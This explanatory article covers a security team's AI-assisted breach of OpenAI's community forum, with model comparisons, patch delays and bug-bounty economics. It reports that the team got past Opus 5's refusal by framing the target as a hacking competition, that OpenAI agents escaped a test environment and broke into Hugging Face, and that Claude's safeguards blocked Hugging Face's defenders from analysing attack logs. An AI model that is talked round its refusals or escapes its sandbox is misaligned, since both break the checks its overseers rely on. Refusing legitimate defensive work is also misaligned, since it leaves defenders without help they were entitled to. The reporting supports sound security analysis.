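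The second step made the forum break-in much more serious. Hacktron says any service using the same sign-in would have given the same access. OpenAI's repair addressed this step. A spokesperson said the company had narrowed what the forum's tokens could do and revoked the affected ones, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*.

The team gained access to the repository less than 72 hours after it first looked at the forum's image handling. Hacktron reported the problem to OpenAI on the morning of 25 July, then took over the employee's account to demonstrate the impact, and stopped testing that afternoon. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse received its report on a Saturday, had a fix by Monday, and began isolating its image processing from the rest of the server.

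Hacktron says it accessed no internal code. Digital Trends writes that the access let the team browse files in the repository, which may mean only that they could have done so. It adds that the repository did not contain the weights of OpenAI's models. OpenAI never approved the proposed change. Hacktron says employees may have connected services such as Slack and email to their accounts, but describes this as potential access.

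### Little money and a lot of skill

The attack on Discourse and OpenAI took an AI agent a few days and people a few hours, according to Hacktron. The team also reports spending less than $3,000 on model usage for HEIF Heist, a two-month project that also attacked Slack, Meta and other companies through the same image library. The share spent on OpenAI must have been smaller.

The researchers' time probably cost far more than their use of the models. If each of the three had worked full-time for two months at $10,000 a month, their pay would have come to $60,000, at least 20 times the model bill. Much of that time went into finding a working attack, which the team could then usually adapt to another company in one or two days.

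The team also had years of experience. Harsh Jaiswal, who led the research, writes in *Breaking into PostHog* that he has hunted for software flaws since 2016 and earned bounties of $115,000 and $50,000 for flaws that let him run code on Meta's and Apple's servers. His colleague Mohan Pedhapati found similar flaws in Discord and in Microsoft's code editor. In 2022 Pedhapati presented research that had compromised 20 widely used applications, including Microsoft Teams, according to Hacktron's *Mohan Pedhapati*.

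The researchers used their experience to choose targets before Claude wrote any of the attack. They chose the forum because they understood how OpenAI's services were connected, and the image library because they knew Discourse was hard to attack directly. Hacktron says skilled human guidance remained important throughout.

"Low-effort" therefore describes the money, the few hours of human work and the access, since the team started as outsiders, but not the skill. In RAND's ranking of attackers, the wider project falls between a lone professional with $10,000 and a criminal group of ten with $1 million. Someone who obtained the finished exploit would have needed much less skill to use it on a forum that had not installed the fix.

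### What changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

The team started on 23 July with Claude Opus 4.8. The model inspected the copy of libheif that came with Discourse and found that it lacked some security fixes. The next day it produced an exploit that worked only with a standard protection switched off. That protection places a program's memory at locations an attacker can't predict. Several more sessions failed to produce one that worked reliably with the protection on.

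Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening. In a new session, the model produced a working exploit for a Mac within three hours and then adapted it to the type of server Discourse uses. By six the next morning, the exploit worked on the researchers' own copy of Discourse. The researchers then left Claude to attack a forum they had set up on Discourse's hosting service, and it succeeded within four hours. They used the resulting program on OpenAI's forum.

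The three hours CNA reports therefore cover only the first working version. The comparison between the models is also informal, because the researchers had found the flaw and built a partly working exploit with Opus 4.8 before they started with Opus 5, and they describe one success on one problem. But they report a similar improvement later in the project, when they moved from Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol for targets they knew almost nothing about.

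Jaiswal's attack on PostHog, a software company, gives a second comparison. Opus 4.6 built an exploit that worked on his own machine but stalled against PostHog's servers, and Opus 4.8 completed it with a lot of help from him. He then gave the same five-step problem to other models. Grok 4.5 finished in about an hour and a half without a hint. Two downloadable models, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, reached the fourth step, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped earlier. Jaiswal puts the better downloadable models roughly four months behind the leading ones. This is one person's judgement of one task, but it matches the low end of AISI's four-to-seven-month estimate for cybersecurity skills in general.

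### Which version of Claude the team used

Reports disagree about whether the team had special access to Claude. Digital Trends says the researchers had only regular Claude and Codex subscriptions. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says they had a "special version" of Claude for "qualified cybersecurity practitioners". Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* also says they used an authorised version that relaxed some limits on hacking.

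There is better evidence that the team used the relaxed version, because two reports describe it specifically and one attributes it to the *Journal*. Digital Trends also used the *Journal*'s report, and "regular subscriptions" may describe only how the team paid, since an approved customer can have an ordinary subscription. All the accounts are consistent with CNA's statement that the team did not use Mythos.

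Even with relaxed limits, Opus 5 refused to write exploits for remote machines, so the team made its test forum look like part of a hacking competition. Opus 5 would probably have refused an attacker without approval more often, and the case doesn't show whether it would have done the same work for an ordinary customer. But such an attacker could try another model. Grok 4.5, which completed Jaiswal's test, was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison that month.

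### The delay between a fix and its installation

The developers of libheif had fixed the flaw before the attack, but the fix had not reached the forum because Debian, the version of Linux on which Discourse's package was based, still supplied the old library. Sources disagree about whether the flaw was listed in the public catalogue of flaws. Hacktron says it was not, and that the developers had changed the code the year before without labelling the change as a security fix. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) identifies the flaw with a catalogue entry published on 19 May 2026.

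Attackers have long looked for flaws that some users have not yet repaired. Jaiswal argues that these delays used to be survivable because few people could quickly turn a complicated flaw into a reliable attack. The time during which a defender is exposed is roughly

days until the fix is installed − days needed to build an exploit

Debian released its fix for the current version of its system on 8 August, 81 days after the catalogue entry Cornelißen cites. Users who installed the update at once would have been exposed for 21 days if building an exploit took 60 days. If it took one day, they would have been exposed for 80 days, almost four times as long, even though Debian was no slower to release the fix.

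A company can shorten the delay by updating its software faster, but it can't install a fix its supplier hasn't released. It can also limit what the faulty part can reach, as Discourse did afterwards.

Better monitoring would have helped too. Across the wider project, the team sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed companies' image processors, but Hacktron knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed, so failed attempts had almost no consequences for the attackers. An alarm for repeated crashes would take little work compared with finding every flaw in advance, though attackers would set it off less often if they could practise on their own copy of the software, as Hacktron did with Discourse.

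### Defenders have the same models

Cheap expertise helps the weaker side most if the stronger side already had experts. OpenAI could afford people like Jaiswal before Claude could write exploits, while a small group of attackers could not afford a large staff. But OpenAI can also use models on a scale that a small group cannot match. According to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, it asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix security weaknesses with Codex. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that gives its most capable hacking models to security companies, which can use them to defend their customers.

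Defenders can also give a model their source code and logs, test openly and repair what they find, which attackers usually can't do. If both sides search for flaws thoroughly, the defender should eventually gain the advantage, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But the repairs have to reach the machines that need them, and the repair for libheif had not reached OpenAI's forum.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI agents on both tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025). They ran agents in 23 hacking contests in which each side attacks the other's machine while protecting its own. The result depended on what counted as a successful defence:

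| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack: gain initial access | 28.3% |
| Defence: repair a flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: repair a flaw and keep the service running | 23.9% |
| Defence: also prevent every intrusion | 15.2% |

The defenders did significantly better than the attackers under the loosest definition. Under the two stricter ones, the difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the sides are equal. The percentages are consistent with about 46 attempts at each task, which is so few that the strictest comparison is compatible with either equal chances or a large advantage for the attacker. The stricter definitions are the realistic ones, because a company can't protect its forum by switching off image uploads every time someone suspects a flaw, and a single intrusion was enough to reach the code.

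The contests were simpler than OpenAI's situation in that each defending agent had a specified machine to protect and could repair it directly. OpenAI's weak point was the combination of a library inside another company's program and tokens that OpenAI had issued.

Safeguards can also keep defenders from using the best models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with Claude, but Claude's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need access within hours, or even minutes, to tools close to the best available,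 according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

Hacktron's approved access and Hugging Face's refusals show why it matters who gets vetted beforehand. A company that waits until it is attacked to apply for access may have to defend itself with a weaker model than the attacker's. Vetting more people in advance would help, but it would also make leaks more likely.

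### What the $6,500 bounty covered

Only part of the attack fell within OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, though several news reports describe the attack as part of the programme. In a comment on Hacktron's post, OpenAI says that testing against the forum was "explicitly excluded". The $6,500 was for the sign-in flaw on OpenAI's side, not for anything the team did to Discourse.

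OpenAI had a reason for the exclusion. Discourse hosts the forum, and OpenAI can't simply authorise people to break into another company's servers. But the exclusion, which a criminal would have ignored, discouraged honest researchers from examining the route that worked. The sign-in flaw mattered because of what an intruder could do after taking over a connected service, which a test confined to OpenAI's own systems might have missed.

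The $6,500 payment was also small for such a serious flaw. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025) reports that OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, so the programme could have paid much more. A researcher who costs $10,000 a month and finds one such flaw each month would lose $3,500 a month at that rate.

OpenAI increased its bug bounty rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and a single report can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). One of OpenAI's sample calculations pays $51,577 for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account after one click, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické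 zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). That is almost eight times what Hacktron received for a takeover that needed no click. OpenAI applied the new rates to bounties from the previous 30 days, which excluded Hacktron, whose post mentioning its award had appeared more than six weeks earlier.

Higher payments make honest research more attractive, but they don't bring an excluded system into scope. A later partnership between OpenAI and Hacktron addresses that gap more directly. Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the researchers will prioritize testing OpenAI's connections with third-party services.

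Researchers at another security company, Cathedral Systems, got into Anthropic's systems in a similar way. They reached several of its business, personnel and IT systems through third-party software during a bug-hunting programme, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* (2026). Anthropic said the researchers had not compromised users' conversations, its source code or its models' weights. OpenAI has since hired Cathedral to test its own defences.

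### Intruders who did not report what they found

Hacktron and Cathedral wanted to report what they found, so neither case shows what a criminal would do with the same tools. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* gives better evidence. An attacker had broken into a server and was using it as a base for attacks on other companies. The server's owner copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine. The files showed that Claude Code had run most of the attacks, with some help from Codex.

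Like Hacktron, this attacker used AI to build exploits for publicly known flaws. OALABS also describes the theft of Bitcoin wallets and research into brokers who sell access to hacked companies. The attacker carelessly left the records on someone else's server, so the logs show that criminals without much discipline can use these tools, but not how often more careful criminals do.

An intruder had also reached private information at OpenAI years before models could write exploits like Hacktron's. In early 2023, someone got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). As far as anyone has reported, the intruder did not obtain training data, algorithms or customer data. We don't know how much effort the break-in took, so we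 can't use it to judge how much easier AI has since made such attacks. But it shows that an attacker could learn OpenAI's secrets from a discussion forum without reaching the systems that hold its models.
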